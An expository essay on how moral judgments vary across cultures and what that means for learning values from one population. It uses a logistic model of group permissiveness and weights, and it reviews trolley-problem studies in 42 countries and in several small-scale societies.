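# Moral judgments across cultures and learning values from one population

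## Shared distinctions, varying judgments and learning from one population

Value learning means fitting a model to people's judgments, choices or behaviour so that a computer system can act on what those people value. The people who supply the data are the source population, and the people whom the system serves, or whose views it has to predict, are the target population. The two often differ. A company might ask several thousand Americans which acts are permissible, fit a model to their answers and sell an assistant built on it in Indonesia, where a user asks whether she may refuse to lend money to her brother. Whether the reply fits her society depends on transfer, which is how well a model fitted to the source population matches the judgments of the target population.

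Transfer depends on how moral judgments vary across societies. People in many countries judge it worse to kill one person as a means of saving several than to cause the same death as a side effect, yet countries differ widely in how many people accept either. A moral distinction is a feature of an act that changes how people judge it, such as whether a death is a means or a side effect. A group's permissiveness is how readily it accepts a kind of act overall, apart from the distinctions it draws among such acts. Differences between societies don't necessarily prevent someone from learning one society's values from another's answers, because some kinds of difference reduce transfer much less than others.

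### What a moral judgment is

In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) describes moral judgments as the evaluative judgments people make in response to a violation of a moral norm, and sorts them into four classes. Evaluations are judgments that something is good or bad, and people can make them about anything, including accidents. Norm judgments are about whether an intentional act, usually one nobody has performed yet, is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. Wrongness judgments are about intentional violations and take account of the agent's reasons, while blame judgments are about how much blame someone deserves. A system that has to decide before it acts mostly needs norm judgments.

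Studies use all of these, and the wording affects their results. Malle cites an experiment in which people judged the theft of clothing worth $1,000 by their own mother, by a classmate or by a foreigner. Their judgments of how bad the theft was changed with how close the thief was to them, but their judgments of how morally wrong it was did not. In surveys, ordinary people even respond differently to "permissible" and "not forbidden", which are logically equivalent. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, notes that people also give different weights to what an agent had in mind and to what the act brought about, depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. So if people in one country are asked about permissibility and people in another are asked about blame, a gap between their answers may have nothing to do with culture.

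### A model of group judgments

For a judgment with two possible answers, permitted or not, a simple model of a group g is:

P(g permits the act) = σ(b_g + Σ_k w_gk · x_k)

The left side is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group calls the act permissible. Each x_k is a feature of the act, equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, or a count, such as the number of people saved. The weight w_gk measures how strongly that feature affects the group's judgments, and a negative weight means it makes the act less acceptable. The term b_g is the group's baseline permissiveness before any features are counted. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, large positive totals give probabilities near 100%, and large negative totals give probabilities near 0%.

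*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses nearly the same form to model answers to the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model adds up weighted features for each of the two outcomes and puts the difference through the logistic function. Each group has its own average weights, and individuals' weights vary around them. The model has no separate term for permissiveness because respondents choose between two outcomes. A question about whether a single act is permissible has no second outcome to subtract, so b supplies the baseline. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) also fits logistic regressions to Moral Machine answers. The simplest model in that paper counts only the value of those saved and leaves out people's resistance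 to intervening at all, so the paper goes on to propose further principles.

The formula is crude. If a feature matters only when another is present, the formula needs an extra term for the combination, and a single probability for a group doesn't show how its members disagree. It is still good enough to distinguish four kinds of difference.

A passenger on a bus might hum quietly, swear under his breath, or make a loud phone call. Swearing has the feature "vulgar" and the call has the feature "disturbs others". In this example, the source population has b = 2, a weight of −1 on vulgarity and a weight of −2 on disturbance. Each row below the source row changes only one thing. The numbers are invented.

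| Group | Humming | Swearing quietly | Loud call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source population | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Stricter overall (b = 0.5) | 62% | 38% | 18% |
| Vulgarity counts for more (weight −3) | 88% | 27% | 50% |
| Vulgarity does not count (weight 0) | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| A loud call is also vulgar | 88% | 73% | 27% |

### Four ways in which groups can differ

When only the level b differs, the target population is stricter or more lenient about every act, as in the second row of the table. The model then gets every percentage wrong but still ranks the acts correctly, because σ always rises with its input. This error is the easiest to fix because only one number is unknown, and a modest set of answers from the target population is enough to estimate it. A larger gap between two percentages does not by itself show that a population gives a feature more weight. The percentages for humming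 and swearing differ by 15 points in the source population and by 24 in the stricter one, although both give vulgarity the same weight.

Real everyday norms show much of this pattern. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as singing, arguing and flirting, were in each of 10 situations. All the societies ranked the 150 combinations in a similar order, but some were generally more permissive. The more permissive societies tended to put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Scores for that priority ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each additional unit was associated with a rating 0.28 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, so the predicted difference between the two countries is roughly 0.9.

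Groups can also agree that a feature matters but disagree about how much. In the same survey, societies with high scores were more relaxed about vulgar behaviour, such as kissing in a job interview, and less relaxed about inconsiderate behaviour, such as laughing out loud in a library. This difference in the size of weights is worse for transfer than a difference in level because it can reverse the order of two acts. In the table, the source population prefers quiet swearing to the loud call, while the group with a weight of −3 prefers the call. A uniform shift in strictness can't correct this reversal, so the developer needs answers from the target population about acts that vary separately in vulgarity and disturbance. The direction of each effect still transfers, since vulgarity counts against an act in both groups.

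Both patterns can change over time within one country. Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with a survey from 2000 to 2003 and found that norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, while flirting had become less acceptable in most of them. The people living in a country today may therefore be a new target population for a model that learned from answers given there twenty years ago.

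A weight of zero means that a group does not draw the distinction at all. In some families it is a fault to pass food with the left hand, and in others nobody notices which hand it was. The harm to transfer is lopsided here. If the source population draws the distinction and the target does not, the model will condemn people for something their neighbours think harmless, but it at least has a weight that a developer can set to zero. If only the target population draws it, the source answers contain nothing from which to estimate the weight, however many of them there are. Quite possibly nobody recorded which hand it was. (In practice an estimate near zero may also come from a small sample or a badly worded question, so it takes more evidence to show that a distinction is absent than that it is present.)

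The remaining difference is in x, the description of the case. Two families may agree that one must help relatives in need, and give that duty the same weight, while only one of them counts a second cousin as a relative. People can likewise differ over who belongs to the group, what counts as an insult and whether a gift is a bribe. A model that learns the right weights from one family can still give the wrong answer about the cousin when applied to the other, because its input is wrong. Collecting more judgments from the target population does not fix this if the developer still describes cases in the source population's terms, because the fitting procedure then adjusts the weights to compensate for the faulty description.

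We often cannot tell from answers alone whether people describe a case differently or weigh its features differently, because the answers depend only on the product of description and weight. Kim and colleagues used one table to translate characters such as "old man" into abstract features for every respondent, so any disagreement about how to describe a character shows up as a difference in weights. Eriksson and colleagues dealt with the problem by also asking what somebody who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main trouble with it. They split the societies into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half on individualistic morality. The correlations between the two halves' replies were 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense. So for everyday manners, people seem to describe the acts in much the same way but weigh them differently. However, respondents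 had to pick from a short list of troubles, more than half of the respondents were students, and averaging across each half can hide an unusual society.

The same agreement may not hold elsewhere. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that cultures get different results in economic games, where people divide money under fixed rules, partly because participants interpret the situation differently. Philosophers had already made a similar point, that two societies may hold the same values but apply them under different conditions. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the relativist's reply that this explains some disagreements but not others, such as those over eating animals, the status of the foetus or the sacrifice of one innocent person for a hundred. The foetus is a difficult example for both sides. One group may not count it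 as a person, which is a difference in x, and another may count it as a person whose claims weigh less, which is a difference in w. If each group reports only whether abortion is permissible, their answers could be identical.

### Three meanings of "limit"

A claim that cultural variation limits what a system can learn from one population may be about prediction, meaning whether the model's outputs match what people in the target population would say. Researchers can test this by asking those people.

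The claim may instead be about whether the system has learned what is right. Even if a model predicted every answer in two countries, that would not show whether either country's answers are correct. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that utilities inferred from Moral Machine answers measure what individuals prefer, whereas classical utilitarians use "utility" to mean something valuable in itself.

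Or the claim may be about whether it is legitimate to use the system on people who had no part in shaping it. They might object even if the system predicted their judgments perfectly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes three theses that line up fairly well with these: that deep moral disagreement exists, that moral truth or justification is relative to a group, and that people ought to tolerate those with whom they disagree. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers think the third does not follow from the other two, although many people believe it does.

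### Why the source is so often WEIRD

Most of psychology has studied populations that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, or WEIRD. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) made the standard critique in *The weirdest people in the world?*. They cite a survey of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples were made up entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. They estimate that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

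The reasons are mostly mundane. Researchers study the people near them, and 99% of the first authors in that count worked at Western universities. *Culture and Attention* adds that student subjects cost little and are familiar with experiments, and that most psychologists trained in North America. Online recruitment has replaced some of the students without making samples much more representative. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) notes that people on crowdsourcing platforms tend to be younger, more educated, more liberal and less religious than others in their country. Developers who buy moral judgments on these platforms are drawing on the same skewed group.

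Samples have diversified slowly. Ten years after the original count, Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) found in *The neglected 95% revisited* that the American share of samples in the same journals had fallen to a little over 60%, mainly because more samples came from other English-speaking and Western European countries. The majority world, outside the wealthy West, supplied 4–5%. Of 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023, Petrutiu and colleagues could trace only 8.7% to Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, though no country was reported for 13.1%. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) put the American share in six leading journals at 59% for 2024.

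Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, defends convenience samples as critical to psychological science. That may well be right for an experiment on whether some mental process exists. A value-learning system needs more than evidence that a process exists, because it has to get the target population's own levels and weights roughly right.

Henrich and colleagues expect a full accounting of human minds to turn up many similarities. They name two situations in which it is reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample. In the first, the sample lies near the middle of the human range, but their review found that WEIRD subjects are often outliers. In the second, researchers already have good evidence that the domain varies little. For moral judgment, getting that evidence means putting the same cases to people in many societies.

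## Trolley problems in 42 countries

Much of the evidence on whether people in different societies draw the same moral distinctions comes from sacrificial dilemmas, hypothetical cases in which someone can kill one person to save several. The best known are the trolley problems. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people about three of them. They found the same ranking of the three cases in every country, but the share of people who accepted each killing varied widely between countries.

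### Switch, Loop and Footbridge

In each case a man in blue sees a runaway boxcar heading for five people on a railway track. It will kill anyone it hits. In Switch, he can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Loop, he can also divert it towards one person, but the side track curves back towards the five, who survive only because the boxcar stops when it hits the one. In Footbridge, he is standing on a bridge over the track beside a large person, and he can push that person into the boxcar's path to slow it enough to spare the five.

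If he acts, one person dies and five live in all three cases. Anyone who counted only deaths would therefore give the same answer each time, but many people don't. One possible reason is that the death in Footbridge is a means of saving the five, since the plan fails if the boxcar misses the large person, while the death in Switch is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if the person on the side track jumped clear. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a side effect of a good result can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from war, where the doctrine forbids bombing civilians in order to win but allows an attack on a weapons factory even if it will kill civilians nearby.

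The other feature is personal force, a term Greene and colleagues introduced in *Pushing moral buttons* (2009) for cases where the agent's own muscles generate the force that strikes the victim. Pushing someone off a bridge involves personal force, unlike flipping a switch. Switch and Footbridge differ in both features, so comparing them can't show which one matters. Loop helps a little, because a person's body stops the boxcar but nobody pushes anybody. However, Awad and colleagues point out that many people find it hard to decide whether the man in Loop intends the death or merely foresees it.

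### The hypothesis of a universal moral grammar

John Mikhail, and Marc Hauser and colleagues, have argued that people everywhere judge such cases with the same unconscious rules. They compare these rules to grammar. English speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and people may likewise condemn the push in Footbridge by rules they can't put into words. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) describes the proposed grammar as a set of rules that takes a dilemma as input and classifies each action as permissible or impermissible. If all humans share these rules, people should distinguish means from side effects whatever their society has taught them.

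Greene and colleagues developed a rival explanation. They argue that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a fast emotional reaction, while people think more slowly and deliberately about diverting a boxcar and are then more willing to count lives. This pattern could also be universal, so under either explanation we would expect roughly the same ranking of the cases in every country.

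If researchers find a pattern in only a few countries, it may come from something those countries share. Awad and colleagues argue that basic cognitive processes or a universal grammar become a more attractive explanation when the pattern appears in a larger and more varied set of countries.

### The same ranking at different levels

The answers came from visitors to the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars. Between June 2017 and March 2019, visitors could choose a "Classic" mode, available in ten languages, that showed the three trolley cases in random order. Each case came with two pictures and the question "What should the man in blue do?" Awad and colleagues kept only people who answered all three, and only countries with at least 200 such people.

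In each of the 42 countries, more people chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge. The averages across countries were 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge.

Awad and colleagues report a Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, of about 0.10 for the gap between Switch and Loop. The usual formula, 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂, gives about 0.21 for 81% and 72%. They may have left out the factor of 2, which would give about 0.11, but the gap is small either way. The countries with the most respondents had nearly the same gap, as we would expect if the differences between countries came mostly from chance in small samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large, and it still varied among countries with large samples. Chance can't easily explain that variation, and Awad and colleagues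 infer that culture strongly influences answers to Footbridge.

Earlier researchers had reported that people in Eastern countries accept fewer sacrifices than people in Western ones, often after comparing the United States with China or Japan. Awad and colleagues found the same difference, but Americans are among the most accepting Westerners and the Chinese and Japanese are among the least accepting people in the East, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between the regions. Asian countries also vary widely. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser likewise warn in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (2016) against generalising from Russians to the Chinese or Japanese, even though Russian culture has collectivist features.

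The respondents were self-selected. Of the about 20,000 who filled in an optional questionnaire, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education. They also leaned left and were not very religious. So 51% is a poor estimate of the share of people worldwide who would approve of the push in Footbridge. Awad and colleagues say that their high figure for that case may partly reflect who took part.

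### A shift of one unit

The inverse of the logistic function σ from the previous section converts 81%, 72% and 51% into totals of 1.45, 0.94 and 0.04. If the baseline b is the total for Switch, moving from Switch to Loop adds a weight of −0.51, and moving from Loop to Footbridge adds a weight of −0.90. Suppose that these averages describe the source population, and that an invented target population has the same weights but a b that is lower by 1.

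| Case | Source total | Source | Target total | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1.45 | 81% | 0.45 | 61% |
| Loop | 0.94 | 72% | −0.06 | 49% |
| Footbridge | 0.04 | 51% | −0.96 | 28% |

The ranking carries over, as it does whenever only b differs. But a system that has to report whether most people would accept an act gets Loop and Footbridge wrong. The closer the source population was to an even split, the smaller the shift that flips the verdict. Footbridge flips after a shift of 0.04, Loop after 0.94 and Switch after 1.45.

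With a hundred answers to Switch from a random sample of the target population, a developer could estimate that population's total to within about 0.4 and correct all three cases. This works only because the weights are assumed to be equal, and in the real data they probably are not. The shift of 1 leaves the gap between Loop and Footbridge at about 21 points and barely changes Cohen's h, so a difference in strictness of that size would not explain why the gap varies between countries. Countries seem to differ in how much weight they give to whatever separates the two cases, unless the website attracts different kinds of people in different countries.

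Jiang and Harvey cite an earlier comparison in which the gap between American and Chinese respondents varied by case. In a side-track case, 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese respondents chose to act, a drop of about 1.4 in log-odds. In a footbridge case, the figures were 39% and 22%, a drop of about 0.8. A developer who applied the side-track drop to the footbridge case would predict that 14% of Chinese respondents would push, but 22% chose to. In both countries, a majority chose to act in the side-track case and not to act in the footbridge case.

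### Relational mobility and reputation

Awad and colleagues looked for country characteristics associated with acceptance of sacrifice, focusing on relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships. Where it is low, people tend to keep the same friends and partners for life and have few chances to replace them. Across the 23 countries with a measure of relational mobility, acceptance was higher where mobility was higher. The correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, religiosity and gross domestic product.

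Asian countries account for most of this correlation. Among them the correlations were 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93, while the other countries clustered at high mobility and high acceptance. But the p-values imply that there were only about six Asian countries, and the 95% confidence interval for the Loop correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.98. With so few countries, some other difference between them could easily produce the same pattern.

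Awad and colleagues propose an explanation based on reputation. In earlier experiments, people saw those who endorse sacrifice as less trustworthy and were less inclined to choose them as partners. Someone who can't easily find new friends has more to lose from giving that impression. She may keep her support for sacrifice to herself, or stop believing in it, because this kind of social pressure can make an idea unthinkable.

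The paper acknowledges two reasons this is uncertain. The experiments on trust took place in Western societies with high relational mobility, so nobody had shown that endorsing sacrifice damages a person's reputation where mobility is low. One could also argue for the opposite prediction, because people who can change partners freely have to compete to be chosen, which might make them more careful not to seem untrustworthy.

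In their own experiments, Jiang and Harvey asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how many people out of 100 would find it acceptable to act in a dilemma, and how likely they themselves would be to act. The two groups' estimates of what others would accept did not differ significantly, but the Chinese participants were less willing to act. Jiang and Harvey suggest that both groups expect a similar amount of disapproval and that the Chinese participants care more about it, though they call these ideas speculative. This fits the reputational explanation fairly well, but they did not measure relational mobility, and their Chinese participants were on average 13 years younger than the English ones.

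If reputation does matter, answers from a society with low relational mobility may partly measure what people think it is safe to say. A model fitted to those answers could predict the next survey very well and still be wrong about what people would want from an assistant in private.

### Tests in other samples

The ranking doesn't depend on the visitors to one website. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) reports a collaborative project that repeated 28 published experiments, including two on trolley problems, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues analyzed the results for the 19 countries with answers to all three cases. In 11 of these, significantly more people accepted Switch than Loop. The difference was not significant in the other eight. Six of them leaned in the same direction and two in the opposite direction, but those two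 had a median of only 39 people per case. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was significant in 16 of the 19.

Across the project's pooled participants, 71% judged it permissible to divert a train in a version of Switch, and 17% judged it permissible to push a man in a version of Footbridge. Another pair of cases involved no pushing and differed only in whether the death was a means or a side effect. In that pair, 64% accepted the death as a side effect and 53% accepted it as a means. The distinction between means and side effect therefore affects judgments even without personal force, but much less than the contrast between Switch and Footbridge suggests.

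The project's 17% for Footbridge is far below the 51% on the Moral Machine website. The difference is about 1.6 on the scale of totals, which is larger than the invented shift above. Differences in the samples may explain part of this gap, and so may the wording of the question, because people tend to answer "Is this permissible?" and "What should the man do?" differently.

Bago and colleagues separated the two features more carefully. They tested 27,502 people in 45 countries and gave each person only one of six trolley cases, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit another. To isolate personal force, they compared a case in which a man flips a switch to drop the victim through a trapdoor with one in which he knocks the victim off the bridge with a pole. Participants rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The researchers sorted the countries into Eastern,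 Southern and Western clusters based on answers about self-driving cars on the Moral Machine website.

| Cluster | Drop when the agent uses personal force | Drop when the death is a means | Extra drop when both are present | Bayes factor for the extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.99 | −0.11 | 0.6 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
| Western | 0.59 | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |

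Personal force lowered the ratings in all three clusters, and so did making the death a means. An interaction between the two would mean that together they lower the ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. A Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit a model with an effect than one without it. Bago and colleagues counted anything above 10 as strong evidence for an effect and anything below 1/10 as strong evidence against one. By that standard, the evidence for the interaction was strong in the West and inconclusive elsewhere.

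The evidence for the interaction was inconclusive in the South and East mostly because too few participants remained after exclusions. The researchers had planned for at least 1,800 in each cluster for this test but had 690 in the South and 323 in the East. They had excluded 80.6% of the whole sample, mainly because more than half of the participants already knew about such dilemmas. When those people were included, the evidence became strong in the South, and with nobody excluded it became strong in the East too. But in a parallel set of dilemmas about people on a speedboat, the evidence was inconclusive in both clusters regardless of who was included. More participants there found the material confusing, and the story was originally written for Americans, so the Eastern and Southern results may partly reflect how well people followed it.

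A developer who fits a model to Western answers would have to decide whether to apply the interaction in the East, where the best estimate is close to zero but the data can't rule out a sizeable effect. If the interaction is absent there, a model that includes it will be too harsh on the acts that combine both features.

Bago and colleagues also expected both features to matter more in collectivist countries, reasoning that people there feel guilt and shame more strongly. They found no strong association between individualism or collectivism and the size of the interaction. The Bayes factor for country-level collectivism in the trolley cases was 1.2, which is almost no evidence in either direction. They also found no evidence that people in collectivist countries accept fewer sacrifices overall. They didn't test relational mobility, so their result doesn't count against the correlations that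 Awad and colleagues reported.

### What a shared ranking can show

Awad and colleagues conclude that basic cognitive processes explain the ranking better than cultural norms do. Jiang and Harvey object that Awad and colleagues offer no evidence for this. The objection seems fair, because norms can be universal too. Every society has to control violence among its members, and probably no large society teaches its children that pushing a person to his death is no worse than diverting a boxcar. People everywhere could therefore rank Footbridge last because they learned similar norms.

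People in two countries could reach the same ranking through different processes. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* distinguishes three ways in which people might come to judge a direct killing worse than an indirect one. They might feel more reluctance to do the harm, less of a pull towards saving the greater number, or both. All three produce the same pattern of judgments, so we can't tell them apart from national percentages alone.

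Jiang and Harvey tested universal moral grammar by replacing the deaths with severe but temporary injuries. On one reading of the hypothesis, this should make no difference, because the grammar prohibits battery as well as homicide. They found no effect of severity in either the English or the Chinese group. This agrees with the hypothesis but doesn't favor it over Greene's account, which makes no explicit prediction about severity. With 94 people in each group, they could also have missed a small effect.

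The similarity across countries may partly reflect who answered. In the 42 countries, respondents were mostly young, educated and secular, and all of them were online. Bago and colleagues' participants were also mostly young and educated, and the researchers caution that "universal" covers only the cultures they tested. Familiarity with the trolley problem does not seem to explain the shared pattern, since in *Many Labs 2* the contrast between Switch and Footbridge was somewhat larger among people who had never met such a problem than among those who had. Schooling is harder to rule out, because it may teach people everywhere to accept an artificial case on its own terms and attend to the same details.

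The ranking is well supported for educated internet users in large states, but its cause is still unsettled. A developer doesn't need to know the cause to predict how students in Turkey or Brazil would rank the three cases. The cause matters when the target population is unlike anyone in the samples, because a process that all humans share should carry over to that population, while a habit learned at school might not. Evidence from small-scale societies, which are communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers with close personal ties and little state administration, could best settle the question. Bago and colleagues did not try to reach these societies, but other researchers have taken trolley problems to a few indigenous communities.

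## Trolley problems in four small-scale societies

Studies of small farming communities, where many people have had little schooling, could help show whether the ranking shared by people in 42 countries depends on education. Researchers have presented sacrificial dilemmas to four such groups: Tseltal Maya in Mexico, Mayangna and Miskito in Nicaragua, Yali in Papua and Kogi in Colombia. The Nicaraguan villagers accepted most sacrifices more readily than people in any of the 42 countries, while the Yali mostly rejected them.

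### Acting and failing to act

Many people judge it worse to cause a harm by acting than to let the same harm happen by doing nothing, which is called the act–omission distinction. Experiments cited in *The omission strategy* found that people think worse of a poisoner than of someone who withholds the antidote, even when the intentions and outcomes match.

Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser tested whether people in a rural Maya community in the highlands of Chiapas judge harmful acts to be morally worse than harmful omissions. In one pair of cases, a truck is heading for five pedestrians, and a bystander either keeps quiet while a man walks into its path or calls a man over from the other side of the road. Jarrett (2010) reports in *The remote rural community that thinks letting someone die is as bad* that the villagers did not judge the acts to be worse. Abarbanell and Hauser got the same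 result with several other stories, including one designed for children, and do not attribute it to poor translation.

The villagers said that a person who acted was more of a cause of the harm than one who didn't, but they didn't blame that person more. So they noticed the difference but seem to have given it no moral weight.

A group of more urban Maya drew the distinction, so its absence in the village isn't a feature of Maya culture as a whole. Abarbanell and Hauser suspect it is absent because the villagers have so many relationships and obligations to one another. Someone who owes his neighbour a warning wrongs him by keeping quiet. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, cite an earlier experiment that fits this idea. Participants drew the distinction when the people in a story were strangers but not when they were friends. The villagers may have pictured neighbours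 where a city dweller would picture strangers. If so, part of the difference lies in x, the description of the case, and city dwellers might answer like the villagers if the story were about their friends.

The rural Maya did judge harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect. Accounts of the study differ on whether they also judged harm by physical contact to be worse. Jarrett writes that they did not, while Winking and Koster attribute a "contact/means" bias to them. That label combines contact and means because pushing someone in front of a vehicle involves both.

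### High acceptance in a Nicaraguan village

Winking and Koster worked in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people who grow rice and beans and keep livestock. Trolleys are unfamiliar there, so half of the cases involved a cattle stampede. In one, a man can close a gate to turn the herd away from five men and towards one. In the other, he can push another man off a fence into a gap, killing that man but stopping the herd. In 2018 the researchers asked 95 adults whether they would act in a randomly chosen case. In 2019 they asked 120 adults to rate the man's action from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

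| Case | Would act (2018) | Mean rating (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley, pull the lever | 93.5% | 3.70 |
| Trolley, push the man | 78.1% | 3.64 |
| Cattle, close the gate | 93.9% | 3.68 |
| Cattle, push the man | 62.1% | 3.44 |

The 2018 figures are higher than those of all 42 countries for the corresponding cases, except that a slightly larger share of people in Vietnam accepted the push in Footbridge than accepted the cattle push here. On the scale given by the inverse of σ, both trolley figures are about 1.2 above the 42-country averages of 81% and 51%. A difference in level b alone would produce equal shifts like these, though the close match is partly luck, since only two people refused to pull the lever.

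The exact size of this shift may not be reliable, because answers changed between interviews. Among people interviewed twice, usually at least a week apart, the share who would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. This corresponds to a drop of 1.4 in the total, more than the whole gap between the village and the 42-country average. Winking and Koster suspect that other parts of the interviews affected the answers, but they call this speculative.

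Villagers may also have tended to agree with whatever the researchers put to them. Winking and Koster reply that nothing in the 2018 study steered people towards the sacrifice. That isn't quite convincing, because participants were asked whether they would take the action, so a habit of saying yes would raise the number who said they would. Their other replies are stronger. The same community had readily condemned people in earlier studies, and participants' unprompted comments in 2019 matched their ratings. Half of the favourable ratings came with a remark about saving more lives, compared with 10% of the unfavourable ones.

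In all four comparisons, participants judged the push less favorably than the lever or the gate, as in the 42 countries. But only the 2018 cattle comparison was statistically significant, and the two trolley ratings were almost identical. The village results therefore give the shared ranking some support, but much less than the internet samples do.

The 2019 study also included the truck cases and a cattle version of them. Participants rated the bystander who kept quiet 3.51 and the one who called a man over 3.58. In the cattle version, the ratings were 3.53 and 3.68. Participants thus rated acting slightly higher than failing to act, the reverse of the usual pattern, and allowing for sampling error, any advantage for silence is at most about a quarter of a point. The villagers therefore seem to resemble the rural Maya in giving the distinction little or no weight, although the Maya rated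 acting and failing to act as about equally bad and the villagers rated them as about equally good.

Most of the volunteered comments only compared one death with five, but some participants mentioned consequences that few Western respondents would think of. One said that burying five people is a lot of work. Another worried about the children the dead men would leave behind, and another said that the Mayangna are few, so five deaths is a great many. This last point has some force in a village of 350, where five deaths would be like the loss of about 1,400 people in a town of 100,000. If villagers imagined the five as members of their own community, some of their apparent permissiveness comes from judging a larger loss than the case describes.

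A focus group of three men and one woman agreed that one should always save the larger number, even if two people would die instead of five. But they said they would not close the gate if the person on the other side were a woman, because it is not good to see a dead woman. The standard cases would not have revealed that the person's sex mattered to them, since everyone in those cases is a man.

### Fear of retaliation among the Yali

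Sorokowski and colleagues replaced the trolley with a falling tree for the Yali, small-scale farmers in Papua, Indonesia. The Yali were less willing than Westerners to sacrifice one person for five, even though this version involved no pushing and so was closer to Switch, where people usually accept the sacrifice, than to Footbridge. Winking and Koster describe the Yali's acceptance rate as lower than any previously reported.

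Sorokowski and colleagues attribute much of the refusal to fear of revenge. If a tree kills five men, their relatives have nobody to blame. If someone makes it kill a different man instead, his relatives can blame that person, and among the Yali they might well try to avenge the death. The dilemma as written ends with one death, but a Yali participant may expect it to lead to an attack on the person who acted, and perhaps to further killings.

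On this reading, the Yali differ in x. They may care about the number of deaths as much as anybody, but expect acting to cause more of them. Winking and Koster conclude that the refusal may come from a calculation of consequences, so the usual labels could be backwards. *Beyond Trolleyology* explains that researchers call approval of such a sacrifice "utilitarian" because it does the most good for the larger number, and disapproval "deontological" because it conforms to a norm such as the one against killing. Neither label describes how a person reached the answer.

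Fear of revenge is a plausible explanation for the low acceptance rate, but the Yali may also simply be stricter about killing. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the victim has no living relatives. If acceptance rose sharply, fear of revenge would be the better explanation. A Yali man who expects revenge might think that sacrificing the one would be right and still refuse because he doesn't want to die, in which case his refusal wouldn't reflect his moral judgment.

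A developer would need to know whether the Yali reject sacrifices because they are strict about killing or because a death could start a feud. A model that represents them as strict about killing would predict that they reject sacrifices even when no feud could follow, and that prediction might be quite wrong.

### One Kogi for five Westerners

All these cases leave open who the victims are. Angarita and Maldonado-Serrano (2025) varied this in *Out-group/in-group personal moral dilemmas in the Kogi worldview*. Their participants were 20 women and 20 men living in a Kogi village in the Sierra Nevada de Santa Marta in northern Colombia. In the study's dilemma, a herd of oxen is heading for five people walking down a slope, and pushing a seated person into the herd's path would save them. Each participant judged four versions of the story. The percentages below are calculated from the individual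 answers printed in the study.

| Person pushed | Five people saved | Judged the push permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Kogi | Kogi | 75% |
| Westerner | Kogi | 72.5% |
| Westerner | Westerners | 65% |
| Kogi | Westerners | 35% |

Answers to the last version differed significantly from answers to each of the others. Of the 40 participants, 17 permitted the push when everyone was Kogi but not when a Kogi would die to save five Westerners, while only one showed the opposite pattern.

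The Kogi participants seem to have objected in particular to sacrificing one of their own for outsiders. If they had simply given outsiders' lives less weight, more of them should have agreed to push a Westerner than a Kogi to save five Kogi, but the two figures are almost equal. The simple formula for group judgments would need an extra term for that combination of victim and beneficiaries, and 40 people can give only a rough estimate of its size.

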